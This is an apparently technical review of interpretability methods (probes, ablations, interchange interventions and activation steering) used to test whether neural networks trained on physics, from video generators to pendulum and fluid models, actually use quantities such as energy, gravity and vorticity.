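The failed forecasts are a more useful comparison than the random numbers because they have the same number of trajectories and coordinates as the valid forecasts. Correlations with kinetic energy, potential energy and the Lagrangian were higher for valid forecasts, while correlations with the third mass's position and its square, which are closer to the input, were higher for failed ones. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce this contrast.

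The difference between valid and failed forecasts was smaller for total energy. Song and colleagues attribute this to energy being constant in time, but correlations that arose largely by chance would produce much the same result. They also acknowledge that most of the failed forecasts collapsed to a nearly constant value. The difference between valid and failed forecasts may therefore reflect this kind of failure rather than inaccurate forecasting in general.

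Song and colleagues used gradient attribution to test whether the correlated coordinates contribute to the forecast. They multiplied each coordinate by the rate at which the log-probability of the predicted digits changes with it, which estimates the effect of scaling that coordinate slightly. They then ranked the coordinates by their correlation with a physical quantity, divided them into groups of 1 to 64, and fitted a line relating each group's attribution to its average correlation. A positive slope means that coordinates more strongly correlated with the quantity tend to influence the forecast more.

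For valid forecasts, the largest positive slopes were in the middle blocks, where the physical correlations also peaked, while the slopes for failed forecasts were generally near zero. This is some evidence that the model uses the correlated coordinates, but the collapsed forecasts complicate the comparison. When a model assigns nearly all its probability to one next digit, small changes to any coordinate barely affect that digit's log-probability. The attributions and the slope are then small whatever the coordinates represent. Scaling a coordinate also changes everything else it encodes, so the method does not isolate energy.

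### Gravity and energy in video models

*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) used a more complete set of baselines on the video generators Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. All three are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step to generate a video. The team simulated 200 videos each of a rolling ball, colliding balls and a ball in flight. They compressed each video into the model's format, called a latent, added a chosen amount of noise and ran one denoising step. They then used linear probes to predict physical quantities from the activations.

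The researchers made sure the quantities could be determined from the videos by giving all balls the same density, so that a ball's visible size fixed its mass. Without this link between size and mass, momentum and kinetic energy would have been impossible to recover, just as absolute energy was in the spring experiment.

The data were split by video, so no video had frames in both the fitting and test sets. Shuffling the quantities across videos and refitting the probes 50 times gave an average R² of −0.056, which is normal for probes fitted to noise.

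Kneifl and colleagues also fitted the same kind of probe to the models' input, a noisy latent and a clean first frame. At the highest noise level, where the noise had about 10,000 times the power of the video signal, these input probes were at chance for every quantity, yet probes on the activations could already read the rolling ball's motion. They conclude that the models add information that the input does not carry, but more precisely, the models make information in the input easier to read. Neither the first frame nor the empty prompt reveals which way a ball will roll, so any information about its direction in the activations must come from traces that survive in the noisy latent.

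Gravity is the clearest example of a quantity that the network has to work out. Its strength varied between videos, and no single frame shows it directly. If z is the ball's height at the start, middle and end of a clip of length T, then

$$g = \frac{4\,(2z_{\text{mid}} - z_{\text{start}} - z_{\text{end}})}{T^2}$$

so an exact calculation needs heights from at least three times. Kneifl and colleagues probed the region around the ball in a single latent frame. The R² for gravity was between 0.07 and 0.12 in the clean latent and between 0.41 and 0.81 in the activations, depending on the model. The compression had already merged several video frames into each latent frame, so the clean latent is a demanding baseline.

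However, the clean latent does not rule out the possibility that the probe predicts gravity from the ball's height. The probed region moves with the ball, so its latent values need not reveal where the ball is in the picture, whereas the activations can encode position. Given the ranges used for gravity, starting height and launch speed, the ball's height alone would predict gravity with an R² of about 0.53 in the last frame and about 0.21 halfway through the clip. Height in one frame therefore cannot explain the highest score, 0.81, but might explain much of the lowest. A probe on the ball's true position in the same frame would show how much.

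Kinetic energy benefits much less from the network's processing. The table compares average scores across blocks when signal and noise had equal power. The probes used the region around the ball for gravity and the whole frame for the total kinetic energy of two colliding balls.

| Model | Gravity, input | Gravity, activations | Kinetic energy, input | Kinetic energy, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
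| Wan 2.1 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The R² of 0.81 for energy in Open-Sora is barely higher than the 0.80 from the input alone. Energy is predictable from the input partly because heavier balls are visibly larger. Total mass had a correlation of 0.73 with kinetic energy in these videos, enough for an R² of about 0.53 without any information about speed.

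Kneifl and colleagues did not include an untrained copy of each model. Random layers also mix information from different frames, so some of the gain over the input might not require training. Jain and Wu's untrained network shows that this possibility is worth testing.

The two studies also differ on velocity. Kneifl and colleagues recovered the rolling ball's speed from Wan 2.1 with an R² of 0.98. Jain and Wu could not recover velocity reliably from Wan 2.2, where their linear probes had an average R² of about −15. A well-regularised probe can always score about zero by predicting the average, so a result this low suggests that the fit went wrong and is poor evidence that velocity is absent. The rolling ball also moved at a constant speed throughout the clip, whereas Jain and Wu's objects bounced and collided.

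### Decoys and new scenes

Kneifl and colleagues used decoy regions to check whether the information was specific to the ball. One decoy was the same size as the ball's region but stayed fixed at the mirror image of the ball's starting position. The other followed the mirror image of the ball's path. The ball's region, only 1–2% of the frame, gave better predictions than either decoy or the whole frame. The moving decoy retained some information about direction because its path revealed how the ball moved. Scores dropped sharply with the fixed decoy.

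The probes could still have relied on visual details of a particular scene. To test this, the team applied them to videos with a different floor, a rolling can in place of the ball, a new camera angle, or five colliding balls instead of two. Without any adjustment, 26 of the 57 R² scores were negative and the median was 0.16. The median correlation between predicted and true values was still 0.896, so the probes mostly ordered the values correctly but gave them on the wrong scale.

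The researchers therefore used ten videos from each new scene to correct the scale and offset of the predictions, leaving the probe's direction unchanged. The median R² was then 0.876 for Wan and 0.905 for CogVideoX, compared with about 0.98 in the original scenes. Open-Sora's fell from 0.842 in the original scenes to 0.295. For all three models, probes on whole frames failed in every new scene except the one with the can. Success in new scenes makes it unlikely that the probes relied on scene-specific details, but they could still have relied on a confound that persists across scenes, such as the distance a ball has travelled.

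Kneifl and colleagues also tried steering the model by pushing its activations towards the probe's direction for rightward motion while it generated a video. They tested 52 random starting points from which the ball normally rolled left.

| Model | Ball rolls right after steering | Ball rolls right after a text instruction | Ball still clearly rolls left after reversed steering |
|---|---|---|---|
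| Wan 2.1 | 45% | 30% | 77% |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 35% | 1.7% | 50% |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 31% | 4% | 33% |

Reversed steering never made the ball roll right, so the effect depended on the direction of steering. But it disrupted many videos. In Open-Sora, the ball still clearly rolled left in only a third of the videos, although reversed steering should have reinforced that motion. For Wan, the advantage of steering over a text instruction is also uncertain with 52 starting points.

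The experiment is evidence that the models use the encoded direction of motion. It does not show whether they use encoded gravity or kinetic energy, because the team found a working steering direction only for left and right. The accurate probes for other quantities used activations averaged over many positions. Shifting the activations at every position along such an average either had no clear effect or ruined the video before the ball changed course.

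## Information that is present but not used

Accurate probes, like those for gravity and kinetic energy in the video models, show that a quantity can be decoded from a layer, but later layers may not use it. In the Ising classifier, for example, a neuron in the last hidden layer could track the energy perfectly without affecting the answer. This would happen if it had the same weight to both output neurons, because the answer depends only on the difference between them.

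To find out whether a network uses a quantity, researchers change the network's internal activity and measure how the output changes. In an ablation, they remove part of the activity, for example by setting a neuron to zero or to its average. In an interchange intervention, they replace part of the activity on one input with its value on another, then let the network finish the computation. Gradient attribution, which Song and colleagues used, only estimates the effect of a very small change.

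### Earlier evidence from language models

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgement. Probes still identified the tense of other sentences with up to 83% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. They did about as well on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from word embeddings pretrained on other text. In networks that started from random embeddings, the probes reached only 60% to 63%.

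Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested more directly whether the language model BERT uses the information it encodes, by removing some of that information. They fitted a linear classifier for a grammatical property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

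| Property | Probe accuracy | Correct words, intact model | Correct words, property removed | Correct words, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Part of speech and phrase starts were both easy to decode, but only part of speech mattered for predicting words. The result for phrase starts depended somewhat on the task. When the target word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%.

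In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) judge an edit by whether it is complete, meaning it fully changes the targeted property, and selective, meaning it leaves other properties alone. They measured both with probes that had no part in making the edit. In their tests on BERT, edits that replaced one value with another, such as singular with plural, were more reliable than edits that deleted the property.

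A probe can also draw on a mixture of used and unused information. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a probe for truth in the language model Gemma 2 into simpler features. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers. Ablating 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%.

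### Exchanging the energies of two pendulum states

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, used interchange interventions to ask whether networks that predict motion use conserved quantities. Their main example is a small network that receives a pendulum's angle θ and angular velocity ω and predicts both one time step later. The pendulum's energy is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\omega^2 - g\cos\theta$$

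where g is the strength of gravity. The procedure has five steps:

1. Record the hidden layer's activity h(s) for many pendulum states s and fit a linear probe for the energy. Scaling the probe's list of weights to length one gives the energy direction û.
2. Choose a target state s and a donor state s′ at random. Replace the target's value along û with the donor's and leave the rest of the activity unchanged.
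3. Let the network finish its prediction from the edited activity, and record how much a chosen output number, the readout, has changed.
4. Repeat this for many pairs and correlate the changes in the readout with the differences in energy between donor and target.
5. Repeat the procedure with a probe fitted to shuffled energies and with a random direction of length one. If either control gives a correlation clearly different from zero, the test is void.

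The edit in step 2 is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h(s) + \hat u\,\big(\hat u \cdot h(s') - \hat u \cdot h(s)\big)$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons and û = (0.6, 0.8). If the target's activity is (1, 2) and the donor's is (3, 4), their values along û are 2.2 and 5. The edit adds 2.8 times û to the target's activity, which gives (2.68, 4.24). The target's value along û is now 5, the same as the donor's, and its value at right angles to û is unchanged.

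The correlation in step 4 is the transfer correlation:

$$\tau = \mathrm{corr}\big(\Delta g,\; E(s') - E(s)\big)$$

Here Δg is the change in the readout, not in gravity. Liao and Cao call a direction "load-bearing" if τ is close to +1, meaning the output follows the donor's energy, and "inert" if τ is close to zero.

The probe recovered the pendulum's energy with an R² of 1.00. With the network's own prediction as the readout, τ was −0.01, so the network appeared not to use the energy direction. Liao and Cao then froze the hidden layer and trained a small extra network, called a head, on its activity. According to the main text, the head was trained to predict the pendulum's turning point, which depends only on the energy, but according to the appendix it was trained to predict the energy itself. With the head's output as the readout, τ was +0.97. Liao and Cao conclude that the training objective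 determines whether a network uses a conserved quantity.

### Why the next step does not need energy

The network already receives everything it needs to predict the next state. For the simulation's time step of 0.02, the new angle and angular velocity are approximately

$$\theta' \approx \theta + 0.02\,\omega, \qquad \omega' \approx \omega - 0.02\,g\sin\theta$$

The energy appears in neither formula. It is computed from θ and ω, so it adds no information once those are known. It also could not replace them, because a pendulum passing its lowest point at a given speed has the same energy whether it is moving left or right, but its next angle depends on the direction.

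The perfect probe score is also unsurprising, because the hidden layer contains many nonlinear functions of only two numbers, and a linear probe can combine them to approximate almost any smooth function of those numbers, including the energy. Even an untrained layer might allow this, but neither of Liao and Cao's controls is an untrained network.

Predicting a pendulum's turning point, unlike predicting its next state, requires a network to compute something equivalent to the energy. The pendulum is momentarily at rest at its largest angle θ_max, so its energy is −g cos θ_max. The Ising classifier has a similar task, because at equilibrium a snapshot's energy contains all its evidence about the phase. So finding an unused energy signal in a network that predicts the next state is no reason to expect one in the Ising classifier.

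### Waves, fluids and shortcuts

Liao and Cao found the same pattern in several other systems, including an electrical circuit that oscillates like a spring, a particle pulled towards a centre, and an orbit.

| System | Quantity | Probe R² | τ for the next state | τ for the trained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | +0.97 |
| Electrical circuit | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
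| Central force | Angular momentum | 0.99 | +0.02 | +1.00 |
| Orbit | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | +0.39 |
| Fluid flow (Poseidon-B) | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | +0.06 | +0.85 |

Poseidon-B is a network with 158 million parameters that other researchers had pretrained to solve the equations of fluids and similar systems. Liao and Cao tested it on 512 pairs of flows. With that many independent pairs, chance typically produces correlations of about ±0.04, so a τ of 0.06 is compatible with zero. However, they made the edit at the narrowest point of a U-shaped network. Such networks usually have connections that carry information around that point, so the output might not depend on the edited copy.

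For the wave equation, Liao and Cao's summary table lists a probe R² of 0.99 for energy and a next-state τ of 0.00. But according to their text, the 0.99 came from a network trained on the energy, and the network trained to predict the next state had an R² of only 0.13. The next-state network therefore barely encoded the energy in a linearly decodable form, so the wave system is not an example of information that is present but unused.

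This may be because the wave equation is linear. Each number in the next state is a weighted sum of numbers in the current one, so the network never has to compute the squares that add up to the energy. The state also contains many numbers, so a layer is much less likely to contain all the necessary squares by accident than it is for the pendulum, whose state has only two.

In a final experiment, Liao and Cao compared 12 networks on a task that offered a misleading shortcut. A probe recovered the relevant quantity from all of them with an R² of 1.00. On data where the shortcut no longer worked, six networks had an accuracy of 0.14 and the other six had an accuracy of 1.00. The head's τ minus the next-state τ was about −0.13 in the first group and +0.66 in the second. Across all 12 networks, this difference had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy.

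This is a good example of networks with equal probe scores behaving very differently, but it is weaker evidence that τ predicts how well a network will generalise. When the data form two tight groups, almost any measure that differs between the groups will have a correlation near 1 with accuracy, so the 12 networks amount to little more than one comparison. Liao and Cao also don't describe the task or how they produced the two groups.

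### Objections to the pendulum experiment

The trained head was almost certain to have a high τ. If the head is linear and predicts energy accurately, it is in effect a second copy of the probe, so moving the activity along the probe's direction must change its output. A nonlinear head could rely on other directions, but it would still depend on energy because Liao and Cao trained it to. The +0.97 therefore confirms that the layer contains the energy, which the probe had already shown. The original network does not use the energy any more than before, since its weights and output did not change. To test whether the objective matters, researchers would have to train whole networks on different targets, as Liao and Cao did for the wave equation.

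The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a separate statistical analysis, which the paper calls conservative, the pendulum's value was +0.17 (95% confidence interval +0.06 to +0.28) instead of +0.97, and the central force's was +0.73 instead of +1.00. Both analyses edit a single direction, and the paper does not explain what else differs between them.

At least one value that Liao and Cao report as a correlation cannot be one, because it is below −1. They give a τ of −1.02 for the momentum of two masses joined by a spring. Elsewhere, the paper gives −0.71 or −0.69 for the same system. The −1.02 may be a mislabelled regression slope.

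That number is half of what they call their cleanest control. They replaced the next-state output with a head that outputs asinh(P), where P is the momentum, and τ changed from −1.02 to +0.60. They attribute this change to the algebraic relation between the momentum and the output. But asinh(P) always rises with P, so the new head was again trained to output a version of the quantity being edited, and we should expect a positive τ.

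The low τ for the next state has a problem of its own. According to the appendix, the readout is a single output coordinate. Suppose it is the angular velocity, and imagine a network that does use the energy, by working out the pendulum's speed from

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\omega^2 = E + g\cos\theta$$

Giving this network a higher energy would make the pendulum swing faster, so the predicted ω would rise if the pendulum was moving in the positive direction and fall if it was moving in the negative one. With equal numbers of each case, the changes would cancel and τ would be about zero, even though the network used the energy every time. The comparison with random directions is also based on slopes, so it doesn't solve this problem. A better readout would be the energy calculated from the predicted θ and ω.

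### Redundant copies

Editing a single direction can also fail to show that a network uses a quantity if the network stores that quantity more than once. Suppose neuron A holds the exact energy and neuron B holds the energy with a little noise. An unpenalised linear probe fitted to plenty of data would read almost entirely from A. If the output depends only on B, exchanging the energy along the probe's direction barely changes the output, even though the network relies completely on energy.

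Liao and Cao's results show how large this effect may be. They varied the number of hidden neurons in the pendulum network and measured τ for a head trained to output the energy.

| Hidden neurons | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| τ for the trained head | +0.36 | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.37 | +0.19 |

The head's task is to output the energy, so it must depend on the energy at every width, yet τ was only 0.19 with 64 neurons. Liao and Cao attribute the decline to redundant copies and therefore treat their high values as lower bounds. By the same reasoning, the values near zero are also lower bounds, but they treat those as evidence that the network does not use the energy.

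Liao and Cao partly addressed this by exchanging 5 and 16 directions at once, and the effect on the next state was still no larger than for random directions. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) recommends the same follow-up when a one-direction edit has no effect. Canby and colleagues' completeness test would be another useful check. It applies a second, independently trained probe to the edited layer. If that probe still decoded the target's energy instead of the donor's, the edit would have missed a copy. Liao and Cao did not report this test.

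Two of their findings hold despite these objections. First, exchanging the energy along the fitted direction did not make the pendulum network's chosen output change with the energy, as we would expect if the network works directly with angle and velocity. Second, the results from the wave-equation networks suggest that the training target can determine whether energy is linearly decodable from a network. The claim that the same representation changes from unused to used does not hold, because the change came from attaching a head that needed the energy.

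### When a network has to infer a quantity

Energy is redundant in these tasks because the input already contains the full state. In other tasks, the network has to infer a missing quantity to make its prediction. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024), Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark trained networks on the motion of a mass on a spring. Each network received a series of positions and velocities and predicted the next pair. The input omitted the spring's frequency and the time step, which varied between series, so the latest position and velocity alone did not determine the next ones.

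For a spring without friction, multiplying the current position and velocity by a 2 by 2 matrix gives the exact next position and velocity. The matrix depends on the frequency and the time step. Kantamneni and colleagues fitted a linear map from this matrix to the network's hidden activity, then replaced the real activity with the map's output. In 18 of 25 networks, the predictions remained better than guessing the average. In two networks, they also generated the activity from an altered time step, and the predictions followed the altered value more closely than when they repeated the test with two rival calculation methods. This is much better evidence that the networks use the matrix than a probe score is, because changing the encoded quantity changed the prediction as the formula specifies. The result held only for springs without friction, and the evidence was much weaker for springs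 with friction.

Such edits often fail even in simple cases. Kantamneni and colleagues also trained 25 networks to infer the number w in y = wx from examples, then tried to set the internal value of w to 0.5. The edit worked fully in four networks, partly in five and not at all in 16. Many of the smaller networks did not encode w. A network can predict y without computing w by multiplying the previous y by the ratio of the new x to the previous x.

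*Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (Bao, 2026) is a partial counterexample to Liao and Cao for energy itself. Bao trained three networks to predict videos of a frictionless pendulum, in which no single frame shows the velocity. Without using the true energies, he searched each network's internal state for a quantity that stayed constant during a swing but differed between swings. The quantities he found correlated with the energy at about 0.97. The same search in six untrained networks gave correlations from 0.17 to 0.91, so a high correlation alone would have been poor evidence of learning.

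When the networks predicted 50 steps ahead without seeing new frames, this energy-like quantity drifted. Bao adjusted the internal state at each step to push the quantity back towards its starting value, which reduced the prediction error by 2.9% to 3.5%. Holding random quantities constant in the same way usually made the predictions worse, with a median increase in error of 54%. In one of the three networks, however, three of 20 random quantities worked better than the energy-like one, and the best reduced the error by 22%.

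The internal value of the energy therefore affects the predictions, at least in two of the networks. It is less clear whether the networks use energy as a separate quantity. The energy-like quantity is a function of the same internal coordinates that encode angle and velocity, so correcting it also corrects those, which would improve the predictions even if a network used only angle and velocity.

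### Removing hidden units from a model of a quantum magnet

Ablation doesn't require a fitted direction, but its results can be just as hard to interpret. Mummaneni and Sajjan (2026), in *Hidden Unit Interpretability in RBM Quantum States*, ablated units in restricted Boltzmann machines, simple networks with one layer of visible units and one layer of hidden units. The visible units were quantum spins arranged in a ring, in which neighbours tend to point in opposite directions. The network assigns each arrangement σ of N spins a number ψ, whose square is proportional to the arrangement's probability:

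$$\psi(\sigma) = e^{\sum_i a_i\sigma_i}\prod_{j} 2\cosh\Big(b_j + \sum_i W_{ji}\sigma_i\Big)$$

Training adjusts the numbers a, b and W to make the average energy as low as possible, so that the network approximates the magnet's lowest-energy state. Each hidden unit j contributes one factor to the product, and ablating the unit removes that factor.

Mummaneni and Sajjan used a network with eight hidden units to model a ring of four spins. Removing unit 3 changed the energy by more than 50% and eliminated the alternating pattern of the spins, while removing unit 0 barely changed the energy. But when they kept only one unit at a time, none of the units, including unit 3, produced the alternating pattern.

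They also compared each unit's weights with a perfectly alternating pattern. Unit 3 was one of the two best matches, with a correlation of 0.735, but this is weak evidence because each unit has only four weights. If those weights were random and normally distributed, the absolute correlation would be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the best of eight units would reach about 0.89 on average. The ablation is far better evidence that unit 3 matters.

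Training minimises the energy, which cannot fall below that of the magnet's lowest-energy state. Removing any unit from a well-trained network can therefore only raise the energy or leave it nearly unchanged. A large increase when unit 3 is removed shows that the unit is important for the network's performance, just as a large loss of accuracy would in a classifier. It does not show that the unit encodes the energy.

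A unit can even appear important when it contributes nothing overall. If b is large, a factor 2cosh(b + x) is almost exactly e^(b + x). Two units with large b and opposite weights then contribute e^(b + x) and e^(b − x), whose product, e^(2b), is the same for every arrangement of spins. Removing both units would therefore leave the state almost unchanged, even though removing only one could change it drastically.

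Experiments on larger rings confirmed that removing one unit at a time gives an incomplete account. Mummaneni and Sajjan trained 280 networks on rings of 8 to 20 spins, and 279 came within 0.1% of the exact energy. They called a unit important if removing it changed the energy or the correlations between spins by more than 30%, then tested networks that kept only the important units.

| Spins in the ring | Energy error with only the important units |
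|---|---|
| 8 | 28% |
| 12 | 49% |
| 16 | 2.4% |
| 20 | 114% |

For each ring size, these figures come from the hidden-layer size that gave the smallest error, so the typical result was worse. The units that seemed unimportant individually were evidently important together. The number of important units grew roughly as N to the power 0.4, while the total number of hidden units grew in proportion to N. Mummaneni and Sajjan see this as a possible sign of growing redundancy, although the fits were only moderately good.

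### What an ablation of the Ising classifier could show

Pruning tests by Manning-Coe and colleagues suggest that any redundant energy signal in their Ising classifier would be in the layer of 100 neurons. When they removed the smallest weights from one layer at a time, the network tolerated large cuts in that layer but was much more sensitive to cuts in the convolutional layers, which have far fewer weights.

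Ablating one of the 100 neurons would therefore reveal little. Nearly all of them follow the energy, and if they contributed equally to the answer, fixing one at its average would reduce the variation in the output by about 1%. Few answers would change, even if the network depended entirely on energy. The effect would also depend on how many neurons are active. In the fully connected Ising networks of Hutchison and Yevick, grokking left fewer active neurons in the later layers, so removing one would probably do more damage, whatever it encoded.

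Ablating all 100 neurons would be equally uninformative, because the network would then give the same output for every snapshot. Removing only the energy direction from this layer would have almost the same effect. Energy accounts for nearly all of the variance in each neuron's pre-activation, so removing it would also remove most of the layer's information about temperature, magnetisation and the phase. Accuracy would fall sharply whichever of these the network used.

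The replacement value matters too. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) shows that, in language models, setting a component to zero and setting it to its average can change its activity by very different amounts. Suppose an Ising neuron's activation rises steadily from 5 at an energy of −512 to 10 at −185. Setting it to zero would correspond to an energy of −839, although no snapshot can have an energy below −512. The network would then process a value that never occurred in training. A fair control should also change the activity by the same amount as the ablation, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) does for an image-recognition network.

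An interchange intervention would be more informative, but not in the last hidden layer. The network's answer depends on a single weighted sum of that layer's activations, so moving them along any fixed direction changes the sum in proportion to the size of the edit, unless the direction is at right angles to the weights. For an accurate energy direction, τ would then be close to +1 or −1 even if the effect on the answer was tiny. The second convolutional layer is a better place for the test because the next layer's output might not depend on the edited direction.

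Suppose a researcher replaces the energy component of an ordered snapshot with an energy of −448 in that layer with values from many donor snapshots. If the network uses energy, its answer should switch from ordered to disordered when the donor's energy rises above about −370, the average at the critical temperature. Donors with equal energies should have equal effects, so if the wide stripes and the snapshot with eight isolated down spins had different effects, the fitted direction would also be carrying magnetisation.

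A failed exchange would not prove that the network does not use energy, since other copies of the energy information could compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes such backups in language models, where components with little effect become important once the main ones are removed. To rule out such copies in the Ising network, the researcher would have to keep editing, and fit a new probe after each edit, until no probe could recover the original energy.

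A successful exchange would show that the answer depends on a signal that closely follows the energy, but not how the network calculates that signal. For example, if the network counted only the unlike pairs inside separate 2 by 2 blocks, exchanging its signal would switch the answer at almost the same point.

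## Steering a model's predicted physics

Steering changes a network's output by pushing its internal activity along a chosen direction:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha v$$

Here h is the activity of one layer, v the direction and α the strength of the push. Steering can move the activity along v to values the network doesn't produce in normal use, whereas an interchange intervention takes the new value from a real donor input. For the Ising neuron in the earlier ablation example, adding 20 to its lowest activation would correspond to an energy of about +800, well above the grid's maximum of +512.

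Steering sometimes works only with vectors much larger than a model's natural changes in activity. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested two language models. The effective steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change in activity between the original task and the target task, while vectors of natural size had little effect.

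Interchange interventions can also create unnatural states, because they combine part of one input's activity with the rest of another's. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that such states are common across many methods and can be harmless or misleading. An edit can mislead, for example, by changing the output through a pathway that is normally inactive. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews work that demonstrated this and a later dispute about how often it happens.

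### What a successful steer supports

If shifting a network's activations along v changes the output as expected, then activity along v can influence the output. A probe score cannot establish this because, as Liao and Cao argue, a network may not use a quantity that a probe can decode. However, steering the output as expected does not establish that v encodes only one particular quantity, or that the steered prediction obeys the laws of physics.

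Changing a model's answer can be easy. In the last hidden layer of the Ising classifier, the answer depends on a single weighted sum, so a large enough edit along almost any direction will flip it. With 100 neurons, a random direction typically has about a tenth of the effect of the best direction, so an edit ten times as large would have the same effect. As with ablations, random directions are therefore a fair control only if the edits are the same size. Directions fitted to temperature or absolute magnetisation would also pass this control, because both vary so closely with energy in that data set.

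A model that predicts the full state of a system allows a stricter test of steering than a classifier does, because a researcher can measure every quantity in the predicted state, including those that steering should not have changed.

### Vortices in the fluid model Walrus

Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, steered Walrus, a large network that predicts the next state of a simulated system from its previous states. Its training data included fluids, exploding stars, sound waves and biological systems. The main experiment used shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past each other and may roll up into vortices. The procedure had four steps:

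1. Choose one group of simulations with vortices and another with smooth, or laminar, flow.
2. Run both groups through Walrus and record the standardised activity of the last block before the decoder, the part that converts internal activity into a prediction.
3. Average the activity within each group and subtract the laminar average from the vortex average. The difference, Δ, is the vortex direction.
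4. Add a multiple of Δ to the activity at every position and time step of a new prediction, or subtract it.

With a for the original activity and double bars for length, the edit is

$$a' = a + \alpha\,\lVert a\rVert^2\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta\rVert^2}$$

Fear and colleagues then rescaled the result to the original length, so a strong push also weakens the original activity. If the added part is three times as long as the original and at right angles to it, the original shrinks to 32% of its strength. The size of the push is also hard to judge because it depends on the lengths of a and Δ, which Fear and colleagues don't report. If a were ten times as long as Δ, a setting of α = 0.3 would add 30 times the average difference between the two kinds of flow.

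They built directions for diffusion and speed in the same way, comparing flows in which a dye spreads quickly or slowly for diffusion, and the same flows sampled at different frame rates for speed. They also tested shear-flow directions on other systems, usually after averaging the directions over all positions, which left only the mix of internal channels.

| Direction | System | Effect of adding | Effect of subtracting |
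|---|---|---|---|
| Vortex | Shear flow | Vortices form in smooth flow | Vortices fade into smooth flow |
| Diffusion | Shear flow | Boundaries between fluids blur | Boundaries sharpen |
| Speed | Shear flow | Vortex forms earlier | Vortex forms later |
| Vortex | Fluid heated from below | Convection starts earlier and is larger | Convection weakens |
| Vortex | Two gases with shock fronts | More and larger rotating regions | Fewer and smaller rotating regions |
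| Speed | Two gases with shock fronts | Fronts move faster | Fronts move slower |
| Vortex | Chemical reaction | Moving spots turn into spirals | Not described |

Fear and colleagues judged all of these outcomes by eye, from images of the predicted fields. They did not measure the change in vorticity, the local rate of rotation, although it is easy to compute from Walrus's predicted velocities. They also report no tests with random directions. Such tests matter most for the chemical system, because it can form spots, spirals or mazes depending on its settings, so many kinds of disturbance might turn one pattern into another. Fear and colleagues suggest instead that Walrus has learned an abstract representation of rotation.

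The directions may also encode properties other than the ones they are named for. Adding the speed direction to the two gases made the shock fronts move faster, but it also created rotating regions along one of them. The vortex direction could include information about viscosity, because four of the ten laminar settings had the highest Reynolds number (the lowest viscosity relative to the flow), compared with three of the 18 vortex settings. The diffusion direction has a similar weakness. The text describes several simulations in each group, but the appendix lists a single setting for each.

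The labels are uncertain. Steering suppressed vortices in a flow whose setting the appendix lists as laminar, and induced them in a smooth flow whose setting it lists under vortices. Either the lists contain errors or each setting includes both kinds of flow.

### Physical or cosmetic

Fear and colleagues ask how steering makes Walrus produce a vortex in a flow that would not normally have one. Steering might create a valid disturbance that Walrus then simulates correctly, it might make Walrus simulate altered but consistent physics, or it might only make the output look more like a vortex.

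Suppressing a vortex is weak evidence that Walrus encodes real physics. Walrus predicts the change from one state to the next, so a push that merely reduced the predicted changes to zero would also preserve the smooth starting flow. Fear and colleagues therefore regard inducing a vortex as the harder test. Moderate pushes, with α between about 0.4 and 0.5, produced well-formed vortices, and the pressure and velocity fields changed along with the visible dye.

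Some results nevertheless look like superficial changes to the output. When the vortex direction kept its spatial layout, subtracting it from a laminar flow inverted the pressure changes that adding it had caused. Fear and colleagues point out that less rotation should flatten the pressure field instead. We would expect inversion if the direction acted partly as a fixed picture added to the output, since subtracting a picture reverses its light and dark areas. This is plausible because only the decoder lies between the edit and the prediction at each time step.

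A direction averaged over positions cannot contain such a picture. Steering with it no longer inverted the pressure field and generally gave more natural results, although the vortices it induced in shear flow were smaller and less well formed. In the gas simulations, the extra rotation appeared mainly at shock fronts, where real vortices tend to form. These results suggest a physical effect. However, shear flows that were further from forming vortices naturally needed stronger steering, and strong steering completely distorted the pressure and velocity fields.

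Two tests would help settle the question. The first is to steer Walrus for a few steps, then pass the resulting state to a conventional fluid solver. If steering created a valid disturbance, the vortex should keep developing in the solver much as it does in Walrus. The second is to track the kinetic energy. In a closed, undriven shear flow, viscosity can only reduce the total kinetic energy, so a steered flow that kept gaining it would be unphysical, even if its vortices looked realistic.

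### A measured effect on storm forecasts

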